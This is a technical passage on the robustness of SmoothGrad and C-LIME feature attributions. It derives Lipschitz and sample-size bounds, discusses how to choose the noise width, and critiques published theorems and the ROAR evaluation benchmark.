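The output range also limits how long an explanation can be. According to *GREAT Score* (2023), a paper on measuring classifier robustness, a smoothed model with outputs between 0 and 1 changes by at most √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ per unit of distance. This bound is correct but twice as large as necessary, because subtracting 0.5 from the outputs puts them between −0.5 and 0.5 without changing the gradient, which halves the bound to 0.40/σ. The expected C-LIME explanation of such a model is therefore never longer than 0.40/σ. With σ = 0.1, this limit is 4.0, so two expected explanations can never differ by more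 than 8.0, and the figure of 8.0 that we got from M = 100 guarantees nothing beyond that.

Confident predictions have much shorter explanations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, states that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed output changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any measurable model with outputs between 0 and 1. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Converting back to probabilities gives

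$$\|\text{C-LIME}(x)\|_2 \le \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar f(x))\big)}{\sigma},$$

where f̄(x) is the model's average output over the noisy copies of x. When this average is 0.5, the limit is 0.40/σ, but at 0.99 it is 0.027/σ. With σ = 0.1, the explanations of any two inputs with averages of at least 0.99 are thus at most 0.53 apart, whatever the distance between the inputs. However, the ranking of the features can still change completely, because both explanations are short. The same caution applies to every bound on L. A change of 0.48 is small for an explanation of length 4 but could reverse the signs of one of length 0.2, so L means little until the user compares the change it allows with the length of the explanation.

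### Bounds for a single input

Both bounds so far are worst cases over all inputs. To judge one explanation, we need the rate at which the explanation changes near that input, and the perturbed samples already contain the information. For SmoothGrad, the matrix of these rates is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,E\big[\nabla f(a)\,z^{T}\big], \qquad a = x + \sigma z,$$

with z standard normal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its two factors, then gives

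$$\text{slope at } x \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{E\,\|\nabla f(a)\|_2^2}$$

This bound is the root-mean-square length of the gradients at the noisy copies, divided by σ. We can tighten it by first subtracting the average gradient from each gradient, which makes it zero for a linear model. The quantity under the root is then the sum of the VarGrad scores over all features.

C-LIME users can calculate a local bound from predictions alone. The factor t² − 1 is uncorrelated with every linear function of the noise, so we can subtract the linear fit from f(a) without changing the second derivative. What remains is the error of the fit. Since t² − 1 has a standard deviation of √2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

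$$\text{slope at } x \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\;e}{\sigma^2},$$

where e is the root-mean-square error of the expected C-LIME fit. A linear fit that matches the model closely in the region of the noisy copies therefore also guarantees an explanation that changes slowly there. For f(x) = x²/2 the bound is exact: the error is σ²/√2, the bound is 1, and the explanation x does change at a rate of 1.

To show how much the bounds differ, we use a one-feature model whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.7 over an interval of width 0.005 and is flat elsewhere. The slope within the interval is 100, so M = 100. We again set σ = 0.1.

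| | Needs | x one noise width from the rise | x three noise widths from the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual slope of the expected explanation | | 12 | 0.7 |
| 0.80M/σ | M | 798 | 798 |
| 0.484/σ² | Outputs between 0 and 1 | 48 | 48 |
| Root-mean-square gradient length / σ | Gradients at the noisy copies | 110 | 15 |
| √2·e/σ² | Predictions at the noisy copies | 19 | 2.6 |

The error of the linear fit gives the best bound at both inputs. The root-mean-square gradient gives a poor bound one noise width from the rise, because a few very steep gradients dominate it, but it gives a better bound than the output range when the input is further from the rise.

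Local bounds have two weaknesses. They describe the slope at x, so a guarantee for a move from x to x′ needs them to hold along the whole line between the two. They also use averages over infinitely many samples, which a user can only estimate. One noise width from the rise, only 1.2% of the noisy copies land on the steep part, so in 54% of SmoothGrad runs with 50 samples, none land there and the estimated slope is zero. Predictions are more reliable in this respect, because about 16% of the copies land beyond the rise and receive the higher score. But the estimate of e is too small when n is not much larger than d, because the regression then has enough coefficients to fit the sampled points closely even if the model is not linear.

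### Finding M for a network

A network's exact Lipschitz constant, which equals M if the network has no jumps, is provably hard to calculate, so in practice users calculate an upper bound instead. The simplest method multiplies the layers' individual bounds. A weight matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and ReLU units add no further stretch, so the product of the largest singular values is at least M.

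The product can be much larger than M. In the two-unit network for |x|, the input layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2, and the output layer adds the two units, which can stretch lengths by another √2. The product is therefore 2, although M is 1, because it counts both units as active at the same time, and they never are. If we stack ten copies of this network, the combined function is still |x|, with M = 1, but the product is 1,024. The resulting value of L would be valid but about a thousand times larger than necessary.

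Calculating gradients at many data points and taking the longest one can instead underestimate M, because it only shows that M is at least that large. In the model with the steep rise, if the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each data point has a 0.5% chance of lying on the rise. A sample of 100 points therefore misses the rise 61% of the time and gives an estimate of zero for M. The stable rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of directions in which they stretch their inputs strongly, is another quick indicator, but it is a heuristic and cannot support a guarantee.

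M also depends on which output is explained. A two-class network typically turns its score into a probability with a logistic function, whose slope is at most 1/4, so M for the probability is at most a quarter of M for the score.

Before training a model, a developer can avoid the problem by choosing an architecture with a built-in Lipschitz constant. Such architectures are the main subject of *Lipschitz Thinking*, which presents Gaussian smoothing as a way to impose a similar constraint on a trained model. For an existing network, though, the range of the outputs will usually give the better value of L.

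### Where the number of features comes in

For a fixed M, L does not depend on the number of features d, but M usually grows with d. If every partial derivative can be as large as m, the gradient can be as long as m√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so its gradient can be as long as about 388m.

The distance between the inputs grows too. Ghorbani and colleagues used a random alteration that moved every pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, each feature changes by only 0.031, but over 150,528 features this adds up to a distance of 12.2. With a noise width of 0.15, in the middle of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommended, the two inputs are 81 noise widths apart. Their noisy copies practically do not overlap. The bound then allows a difference of 2M, the largest possible, so the theorem guarantees nothing for this alteration, even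 though a person can hardly see it.

For the guarantee to limit the change in the explanation to a tenth of M, the altered input must be less than 0.125σ, or 0.019, from the original. That distance allows about 20 of the 150,528 values to change by one intensity level each. Wider noise would extend the guarantee to larger alterations but reduce fidelity somewhat.

These figures are for the worst case, which requires gradients that exactly reverse direction between the two inputs. SmoothGrad explanations of images may well be much more stable than this, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem is far more informative for tabular data. The bankruptcy dataset has 15 features, so changing every standardised feature by 0.1 moves the input a distance of 0.39. With σ = 1, the bound is then 0.31M.

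### Allowing for rare exceptions

A single steep spot anywhere determines M, even if no real input ever comes near it. A probabilistic Lipschitz condition is more forgiving. It requires that for two inputs drawn at random from the data and at most r apart,

$$P\big(|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The bound with constant L may thus fail for a fraction α of the pairs. Astuteness, a similar measure for explanations, is the probability that two nearby inputs get similar explanations.

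If the data for the model with the steep rise are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and r = 0.01, about 99% of the pairs lie entirely on a flat part. The model therefore meets the condition with L = 0 and α = 0.01, although its ordinary Lipschitz constant is 100. Most users would see the same output for both inputs in a pair.

But these values do not apply to the explanations. With σ = 0.1, the noisy copies of every input within 0.2 of the rise reach it fairly often. If the rise is in the middle of the data, 40% of the inputs are that close, and their expected explanations change from point to point. Smoothing reduces the effect of the rise on any one explanation but spreads it to many more inputs. Also, the condition concerns inputs drawn from the data, while the noisy copies often lie outside the data, where the model may behave differently.

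A condition on the noisy copies themselves avoids both problems. Suppose that the gradient is no longer than m at all but a fraction α of the noisy copies of x, and no longer than M at the rest. The root-mean-square length is then at most √(m² + αM²), so

$$\text{slope at } x \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{m^2 + \alpha M^2}}{\sigma}$$

With m = 1, M = 100 and σ = 0.1, this gives 100 for α = 1% and 14 for α = 0.01%. Steep spots therefore matter less when they are rare, but M becomes negligible only when α is tiny.

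Astuteness only describes typical pairs. An adversary who wants to change an explanation can look for pairs that the probability doesn't cover, so if they may have chosen the inputs, only a bound that holds for every pair is adequate.

### Changes to the model

The theorem compares explanations of two inputs under the same model. Users also compare explanations across models, for example after retraining. *On the robustness of removal-based feature attributions* examines changes to both the input and the model, for methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it.

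Occlusion is the simplest such method. It replaces feature i with a fixed baseline value and reports how much the output drops. If f changes by at most M per unit of distance, both outputs change by at most MD when the input moves by D, so the attribution changes by at most 2MD. Occlusion needs no smoothing because it compares outputs, which change gradually in a network without jumps even where the gradient does not. C-LIME has the advantage for a decision tree, because occlusion jumps whenever the output does, while the bound of 0.484/σ² still holds for C-LIME's expected explanation.

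If retraining changes the output by at most η at any input, each occlusion score changes by at most 2η. A comparable guarantee for C-LIME follows from its linearity: the difference between the explanations of two models is the explanation of the difference between the models. If that difference lies between −η and η everywhere, the limit on the length of an explanation gives

$$\|\text{C-LIME}^{f}(x) - \text{C-LIME}^{g}(x)\|_2 \le \frac{0.80\,\eta}{\sigma}$$

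With σ = 0.1, two models whose outputs never differ by more than 0.01 have expected explanations that differ by at most 0.08. SmoothGrad has the same guarantee for models without jumps. The plain gradient has no such guarantee, because a ripple in the output can be arbitrarily steep even when it is too small to notice.

The explanations depend on the models' outputs at the noisy copies, so agreement on the test data is not enough for this guarantee. To check a particular input, a user can run both models on the same noisy copies of it and calculate the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. Dividing that difference by σ gives an estimated upper limit on the distance between the two expected explanations, without requiring the user to know η.

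## Choosing the noise width

Wider noise lowers the Lipschitz constant, but the explanation then describes a more blurred version of the model. If the outputs are bounded, a large enough σ brings every expected C-LIME explanation close to zero, making the explanations robust but useless. The choice of σ affects SmoothGrad and C-LIME equally. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, concludes from their equivalence that using gradients or perturbations makes no meaningful difference on average, so the choice of σ matters more.

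### One factor for robustness and signal

The function f(x) = sin(kx) has the derivative k·cos(kx). At a noisy copy x + σz, with z standard normal, the derivative is k·cos(kx)cos(kσz) − k·sin(kx)sin(kσz). The second term averages to zero, because z and −z are equally likely, and cos(kσz) averages to exp(−k²σ²/2). The expected explanation is therefore

$$SG(x) = k\,e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

With k = 10, σ = 0.1 keeps 61% of the gradient's amplitude and σ = 0.3 keeps 1%. The Lipschitz constant is k² times the same exponential factor, so it falls from 100 without noise to 61 and then to 1.1. The explanation is no more robust relative to its own size, because at every σ it can change at a rate of up to 10 times its amplitude per unit of distance.

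Smoothing does better when a model combines slow and fast variation, which is the case SmoothGrad was designed for. The derivative of sin(x) + 0.1·sin(30x) is cos(x) + 3·cos(30x), so a ripple that moves the output by at most 0.1 dominates the gradient. Noise with σ = 0.1 keeps 99.5% of the slow part and 1.1% of the ripple. The Lipschitz constant of the explanation drops from about 91 to about 2, and the explanation still shows the main trend.

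The noise cannot distinguish a meaningless ripple from a real effect that happens to vary quickly, though. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 2·sin(x₁) + sin(10x₂) at the point (0, 0):

- The plain gradient is (2, 10), so the second feature ranks first.
- With σ = 0.1, the explanation is (1.99, 6.07).
- With σ = 0.2, it is (1.96, 1.35), and the first feature ranks first.

Each ranking is correct for changes of a different size. Raising the first feature by 0.01 adds 0.02 to the output, while raising the second by the same amount adds 0.10. Raising the first feature by 1 adds 1.68, while raising the second by 1 subtracts 0.54.

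*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes this in terms of frequencies. Taking the gradient amplifies fast variation and adding noise suppresses it, so together they favour a band of intermediate frequencies. The sine example shows where this band lies for the signed average, since k·exp(−k²σ²/2) is largest at k = 1/σ, a wavelength of about 6.3σ.

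The paper derives a similar filter for the average of squared gradients, but it fails for the sine. The average squared derivative is (k²/2)(1 + exp(−2k²σ²)cos(2kx)). For k = 10, this approaches 50 rather than zero as σ grows. Noise makes the squared explanation more similar from one input to the next, but it does not remove the contribution of fast ripples in the function. The paper also claims that the squared version's attributions can contradict each other at different values of σ, which fits the change of ranking above.

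### What experiments show about the trade-off

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, tested whether smoothing makes explanations less dependent on incidental details of training. They trained two ResNet50 image classifiers on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and explained the same test images with both. They also compared published networks that differed in training recipe or architecture. The smoothed maps used a σ of 15% of the pixel range and 100 samples. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two images look, and equals 1 when they are identical. Overlap is the number of pixels in both maps' top 500, divided by the number in at least one map's top 500.

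| Difference between the two networks | Similarity, plain gradient | Similarity, SmoothGrad | Overlap, plain gradient | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Architecture: ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Architecture: Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

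The overlap roughly doubled but remained low. A value of 0.122 means that the two maps share about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Overlap is the most convincing of the paper's measures because it does not depend on the length of the explanations. Ye and Farnia also report that the straight-line distance between the two networks' maps falls steadily as σ grows, but this would happen even if smoothing only shortened the maps, as it does for the sine. The experiment also measures stability to changes in the model, which Ye and Farnia point out does not imply robustness to adversarial changes in the input.

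They measured fidelity, the other side of the trade-off, as closeness to the plain gradient. The distance between the smoothed and plain maps grew with σ on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They also prove an upper bound on this distance proportional to σ√d. This definition makes the plain gradient perfectly faithful, which suits someone who wants to know how the network reacts to tiny changes. But where the output is saturated, moving away from the plain gradient can improve the explanation.

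Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) also use the plain gradient as the reference in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, but compare how fine-grained the maps are. They calculate each map's average spatial frequency, which is high for speckled maps, and treat the change caused by smoothing as a proxy for lost faithfulness. Averaged over 1,000 images, SmoothGrad lowered this frequency by 27% for a small ReLU network, by 6% for a ResNet50 and by less than 1% for a vision transformer. When they trained the small network with a smoothed ReLU, its plain gradient was already less speckled than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and SmoothGrad lowered the frequency by only another 3%.

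The same σ can therefore change one network's explanations a lot and another's hardly at all, so it is better not to copy a value from a paper about a different architecture. The results also suggest that a developer who can still retrain the model should consider making it smoother instead of blurring its explanations. However, the proxy is a weak test of faithfulness because it ignores where the highlights are in the image. A map whose highlights had moved to the wrong object would get the same score.

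### Fidelity for changes of a given size

It is more useful to define fidelity for changes of the size the user wants to understand. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a score responds when the features vary by about r. We can add noise of width r to copies of the input and use the explanation's coefficients to predict the model's output on them. Fidelity is then the share of the variation in the output that the predictions account for. C-LIME with σ = r minimises the squared error of these predictions, so in expectation no other σ can give higher fidelity for changes of that size.

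The table shows this for f(x) = sin(10x) at x = 0, with r = 0.1.

| σ used for the explanation | Coefficient at x = 0 | Lipschitz constant | Variation explained at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 10.0 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 8.8 | 88 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 3.2 | 32 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 14 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3% |

Going from σ = 0 to σ = 0.1 improves both robustness and fidelity. Beyond 0.1, the user has to trade one for the other. In general, widening the noise is the same as averaging the narrower explanation over additional noise, which never increases a Lipschitz constant. So a σ below r has no advantage in expectation over σ = r, because the explanation is no more faithful for the changes of interest and its Lipschitz constant is no smaller.

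This works well for tabular data, where an analyst can say that incomes typically vary by 5,000. It is less helpful for photographs, because hardly anyone wants to know what happens when every pixel changes independently by 15%.

### Where the noisy copies lie

In many dimensions, the noisy copies are much farther than σ from the input x, so describing them as "near the input" is misleading. The squared distance between a copy and x is the sum of d squared noise values that average σ² each, so the distance is about σ√d. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7σ, whatever the number of features. For a 224 × 224 colour image, almost all the copies lie in a thin shell about 388σ from x.

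With σ = 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a noisy copy is 58 away from the original. For comparison, a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 is 97 away from a uniformly grey image of the same brightness. But the noise is spread over all directions, so a copy typically moves only 0.15 along any fixed direction. A noisy photograph of a dog is therefore far from the original but hardly any closer to a photograph of a cat.

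Noise with σ = 0.15 changes an image's texture by adding differences of about 0.21 between neighbouring pixels, so every copy of a clear blue sky is grainy. A network trained only on clean photographs may respond to the grain, and SmoothGrad then averages gradients from images unlike any in the training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the greatest effect on objects in front of a uniform background, and they thought noise might affect the network's sensitivity differently for different textures.

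The problem also occurs with tabular data, even with two features. Suppose a credit model uses an applicant's stated income x₁ and verified income x₂, both standardised, and the two always agree in the training data. The model has learned

$$f(x) = x_1 + 10\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 0.2)$$

The second term is zero for every real applicant. With σ = 0.05, the expected explanation is (1.02, −0.02), which describes the model's behaviour on real applicants well. With σ = 0.3, the two incomes differ by more than 0.2 in the relevant direction in 32% of the noisy copies, and the expected explanation becomes (4.2, −3.2). Verified income now appears to lower the score considerably, which is true of the model only for applicants who do not exist in the data. Using more noisy copies will not change this expected explanation.

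*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists perturbations outside the region occupied by real data as a common cause of misleading attributions. They are easy to produce by accident with standardised data, because σ = 1 looks like a natural choice. With 15 features, this width puts the noisy copies about 3.9 from the input, while two unrelated records are about 5.5 apart if the features are independent. An explanation with σ = 1 therefore describes the model across much of the dataset rather than near one record.

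Some noisy copies are not valid inputs because some of their pixel values fall outside the range an image can have. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, applied SmoothGrad to 1,000 ImageNet photographs with σ at 20% of the pixel range. On average, 12.6% of the pixel values in the noisy copies were out of range, and every photograph was affected.

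### Whether the highlighted pixels matter

If SmoothGrad ranks the important pixels first, removing them should make the image harder to classify. Simply deleting them and running the model again is a poor test, because the deletion itself confuses the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore developed ROAR (Remove and Retrain):

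1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good ranking causes a larger drop.

Retraining greatly improves accuracy on photographs with missing pixels. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs was right 0.5% of the time. Retrained networks were right 63.5% of the time, compared with 76.7% on intact photographs.

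With 15 samples, ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single plain gradient, which was itself no better than random. According to figures reproduced in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019), removing the 90% of pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest left an accuracy of 66.8%, so those pixels were less useful than a random selection. VarGrad and averaging squared gradients both did far better than random, but C-LIME can't reproduce either.

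This does not show that the signed average is worthless. If the ranking uses signed values, pixels with strongly negative gradients come last and stay in the image, even though they may matter a lot. Squaring the finished average would avoid this without changing the samples. Also, a network trained on altered images is not the network being explained. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the network trained on altered images can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

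A more serious problem for choosing σ is that ROAR gives smoother maps better scores. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) smoothed its own method's maps, their ROAR results on CIFAR-10 improved to match those of two competing methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested this systematically. Blurring the finished maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score under ROAD, a successor of ROAR, in 78 of 81. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model. A larger σ also usually makes maps less speckled, so a better ROAR score at a larger σ may reflect only their appearance. To compare values of σ with ROAR, a user should first blur the maps for all of them to a similar degree.

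### Setting σ for each feature or input

Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel its own noise width so that few of its noisy copies fall outside the valid range. At their recommended setting, σ is the pixel's distance to the nearer end of the range divided by 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a pixel 0.1 from either end of the range gets 0.045, and a white or black pixel gets no noise.

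The maps look cleaner, and on the VGG16 network their sparseness score rose from 0.533 with SmoothGrad to 0.561. The score measures how concentrated the highlights are, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics assess explanations only indirectly. The method also loses the guarantees, because C-LIME cannot estimate a coefficient for a feature that never varies, and the robustness bound for unequal noise widths depends on the smallest width, which can be zero here.

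Choosing σ separately for each image has a similar drawback. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour pick the σ that maximises a similarity score between the noise and the network, and they report better results on Food101, a collection of food photographs, than with the usual 10% rule. The score uses the filter formula for squared gradients that fails for the sine, so we treat the score as a heuristic.

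The robustness theorem compares two inputs under the same noise. Its proof relies on overlap between the two sets of noisy copies, and in high dimensions even a slight change in σ removes most of that overlap. For a 224 × 224 image, raising σ by 1% for one input moves its shell of noisy copies outwards by 3.9σ, several times the shell's thickness, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

The same paper also proposes SpectralLens, which averages squared explanations over many values of σ, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, so the user doesn't have to choose one. However, this range includes values arbitrarily close to zero. For a single ReLU unit, the squared explanation at a given σ has a slope of 0.40/σ at the kink, and the average of 1/σ over this range is infinite, so the combined explanation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Starting the range at 0.05 makes the constant finite and limits the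 slope at the kink to 1.26.

### A procedure

Most users still take σ from convention. *NoiseGrad* (2021) used 20% of the input range because that gave SmoothGrad its best scores in most of the paper's experiments, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used σ = 0.1 with 20 samples. A bare number like 0.1 is ambiguous, since it is 10% of the range for pixels scaled from 0 to 1 but only 0.04% for pixels from 0 to 255. Scanning a few values is more reliable:

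1. **Decide on the size of change, r, that the explanation should describe.** For images, where r has no obvious value, scan from about 2% to 30% of the pixel range.
2. **Choose 20 or more inputs for tuning**, and for each a few neighbours that differ from it by a realistic amount. Leave out the inputs whose explanations you will report.
3. **Calculate explanations for six or so values of σ.** Draw one set of standard normal noise and multiply it by each σ, so that differences between the explanations come from σ and not from new random draws.
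4. **Record the relative change**, which is the distance between the explanations of an input and its neighbour, divided by the length of the input's explanation. Dividing by the length prevents a shrinking explanation from looking robust.
5. **Record the fidelity** as the share of variation explained at r. For images, use a removal test instead.
6. **Check the noisy copies.** Record how many keep the original prediction and how many values fall outside the valid range.
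7. **Plot relative change and fidelity against σ together**, and take the smallest σ, no lower than r, at which the relative change is acceptable. Use this σ for every input.

If σ is too small, the explanations of neighbouring inputs differ nearly as much as their plain gradients do. A σ that is too large is easier to overlook because the maps look smooth. The signs are explanations with small norm that are almost the same for unrelated inputs, fidelity near zero, and noisy copies that the model no longer classifies correctly. If no σ gives both acceptable robustness and fidelity, the model is too irregular at that scale for a single linear explanation, and the user should report this instead of picking the best-looking map.

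Tuning σ on separate inputs also guards against choosing the value that confirms what the user already believes, which Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour warn about. The finished explanation should include σ, the feature scaling, any clipping, and whether the average is signed, absolute or squared. Listing the top features at half and twice the chosen σ also helps. If the top features differ across these widths, as in the two-sine example, the reader needs to know that the ranking holds only for changes of a particular size.

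## Choosing the number of samples

The sample size n determines how close the sampled explanation comes to the expected explanation, which itself depends on the noise width. For both methods, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error at a given n depends on the model, and the published bounds are a poor guide to it because they assume the worst case, leave a constant unspecified and, for C-LIME, describe a regression without an intercept. A short pilot run gives a much better estimate of the n a user needs.

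### SmoothGrad: the published bound

Agarwal and colleagues state their result for SmoothGrad as Proposition 1. If the gradient is never longer than M and

$$n \ge C\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta},$$

then the sampled explanation lies within ε of the expected one with a probability of at least 1 − δ. C is an absolute constant, which means that one value works for every model. The proposition does not give that value, so nobody can calculate n from it.

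The proof treats the features separately:

1. Allow each feature an error of at most ε/√d, so that the d errors together have a length of at most ε.
2. Apply a Chernoff bound to each feature, with a failure probability of δ/d. Such a bound limits the chance that an average of bounded random numbers ends up far from its mean.
3. Add the d failure probabilities, which gives δ.

Step 2 does not lead to the stated n. For numbers between −M and M, the standard bound needs 2(M/t)² ln(2d/δ) samples to reach a tolerance of t. Inserting t = ε/√d gives

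$$n \ge 2d\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{2d}{\delta},$$

with a factor of d that the proposition lacks. For ε = 0.1M and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 19,000 samples for 15 features and 470 million for a 224 × 224 colour image.

The proposition itself is correct, though. The proof is wasteful because it allows every partial derivative to be as large as M at the same time, when the gradient as a whole is no longer than M. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, a paper on neural networks with random units, contains a bound for averages of whole vectors. Applied to gradients, it states that with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

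$$\|SG_n(x) - SG(x)\|_2 \le \frac{M}{\sqrt{n}}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)$$

This bound does not depend on the number of features, even logarithmically. The proof starts from the average squared error, which is the variance of a single gradient divided by n and so is at most M²/n. The average error is therefore at most M/√n. Replacing one of the n gradients changes the error by at most 2M/n, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds, with high probability, how far the error exceeds its average.

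At δ = 0.05, the bracket equals 3.45. The table shows the result for two inputs from the earlier tabular example, which had 15 standardised features and σ = 1. Changing every feature by 0.1 could move the expected explanation by up to 0.31M, and two sampled explanations can differ by a further 2ε.

| Samples per explanation | Error bound ε | Limit on the difference between the two sampled explanations |
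|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.49M | 1.28M |
| 1,190 | 0.10M | 0.51M |
| 119,000 | 0.01M | 0.33M |

At the conventional 50 samples, sampling error accounts for about three quarters of the limit. Beyond about a thousand samples, most of the limit comes from the change in the input, and a further hundredfold increase in n only lowers it from 0.51M to 0.33M. The limits in the last column hold with a probability of at least 90%, because each of the two explanations has a 5% chance of exceeding its tolerance.

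To keep all 1,000 explanations within tolerance with a total failure probability of 5%, a user has to set δ to 0.00005 for each. That raises n from 1,190 to 2,970, so covering many inputs takes few extra samples compared with reducing ε.

### Using the variance instead of M

For some models the bound is fairly tight. With f(x) = |x| at x = 0, half the gradients are +1 and half are −1, and keeping the error to at most 0.1 takes about 400 samples, a third of what the bound requires. But for many models M is set by a steep region that few noisy copies reach, and the bound then requires far more samples than needed.

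Let s² be the sum of the VarGrad scores, which is the variance of the partial derivatives at the noisy copies, summed over all features. The root-mean-square error of SmoothGrad is exactly s/√n. By Chebyshev's inequality, n = s²/(δε²) samples guarantee a tolerance of ε, which is 20(s/ε)² samples at δ = 0.05. This number does not depend on M.

A sharper bound uses both quantities. *Non-asymptotic Optimal Prediction Error for Growing-dimensional Partially Functional Linear Models* (2020) quotes it from earlier work by Pinelis. For gradients it reads

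$$\|SG_n(x) - SG(x)\|_2 \le \frac{2M\ln(2/\delta)}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E\|\nabla f(a)\|_2^2\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

M now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n, so it matters less and less as n grows.

We can compare these bounds on the earlier one-feature model with the steep rise, for which M = 100. One noise width from the rise, with σ = 0.1, the expected explanation is 1.2 and the root-mean-square gradient is only 11. For a tolerance of 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the required sample sizes are:

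- 3 million from M alone
- 60,000 from Chebyshev's inequality
- 29,000 from the bound that uses both M and the mean square
- 12,000 from the normal approximation, which treats the error as Gaussian and sets n = (2s/ε)²

The normal approximation is usually good for n this large, since about 140 of the 12,000 copies land on the rise, but it is not a guarantee.

The same calculation shows that the conventional 50 samples can be too few. SmoothGrad exists because gradients fluctuate, and the more they fluctuate, the larger s is relative to the explanation. If s is five times the length of the expected explanation, 50 samples leave a root-mean-square error of 71% of that length, and reducing the error to 10% takes 2,500 samples. A map can look settled at 50 samples while its individual pixel values are still inaccurate, because the eye averages over neighbouring pixels.

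### C-LIME: the published bound

For C-LIME, Agarwal and colleagues prove a separate result, Theorem 3. It covers models with outputs between −1 and 1 and requires

$$n \ge \frac{C\,d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\left(\varepsilon\sigma^2,\;\; \varepsilon\sigma^3/\|x\|_2,\;\; \|x\|_2,\;\; 1/\sigma^2\right)^2},$$

where C is again an unspecified constant and the power of σ in the second term is the one from the proof.

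A typical record with 15 standardised features has ‖x‖ = √15. With σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 86C and the smallest term in the minimum is 0.1/√15 = 0.026, so n is about 128,000 times C. Reducing σ to 0.1 makes the smallest term a thousand times smaller and n a million times larger, or about 128 billion times C. At x = 0, the average record in standardised data, the minimum is zero and the theorem gives no finite sample size.

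The proof writes the expected explanation as A⁻¹b, where A is the average of aaᵀ over all possible noisy copies and b is the average of a·f(a). The sampled explanation is Â⁻¹b̂, with the same averages taken over n copies. The difference between the two is at most

$$\|A^{-1}\|\,\|b - \hat b\| \;+\; \|A^{-1} - \hat A^{-1}\|\,\|\hat b\|$$

Agarwal and colleagues limit each of the four factors separately:

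| Factor | Limit | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| ‖A⁻¹‖ | 1/σ² | Holds for every n |
| ‖b − b̂‖ | εσ²/2 | Enough samples to average a·f(a) accurately |
| ‖A⁻¹ − Â⁻¹‖ | ε/(4‖x‖) | Enough samples to estimate the inverse of A accurately |
| ‖b̂‖ | 2‖x‖ | Enough samples to keep b̂ close to b |

Each product is then at most ε/2, so the two add up to at most ε. The third factor causes the huge numbers above, because A⁻¹ has entries of order 1/σ² when σ is small, and the proof requires a small absolute error in every entry.

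### The missing intercept

A⁻¹b solves a regression without an intercept, which, as we saw, gives nonzero coefficients even for a constant model. The paper says one can ignore the intercept if the data are centred, but its proof uses the uncentred copies.

With several features and a model that always outputs 1, the regression has A = σ²I + xxᵀ and b = x, which gives

$$A^{-1}b = \frac{x}{\sigma^2 + \|x\|_2^2}$$

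For the typical record with σ = 1, this vector has a length of 0.24, and more samples bring the result closer to it instead of to zero. The error also affects ordinary classifiers. The probabilities of two classes add up to 1, so their explanations should add up to zero, but without an intercept they add up to the vector above.

This is also why the bound depends on ‖x‖, which changes with the zero point of each feature's scale. Recording a temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius adds 273 to one entry of x. With the same noisy copies, a regression with an intercept gives the same coefficients and the same error on either scale, but Theorem 3 requires far more samples when the temperature is in kelvins.

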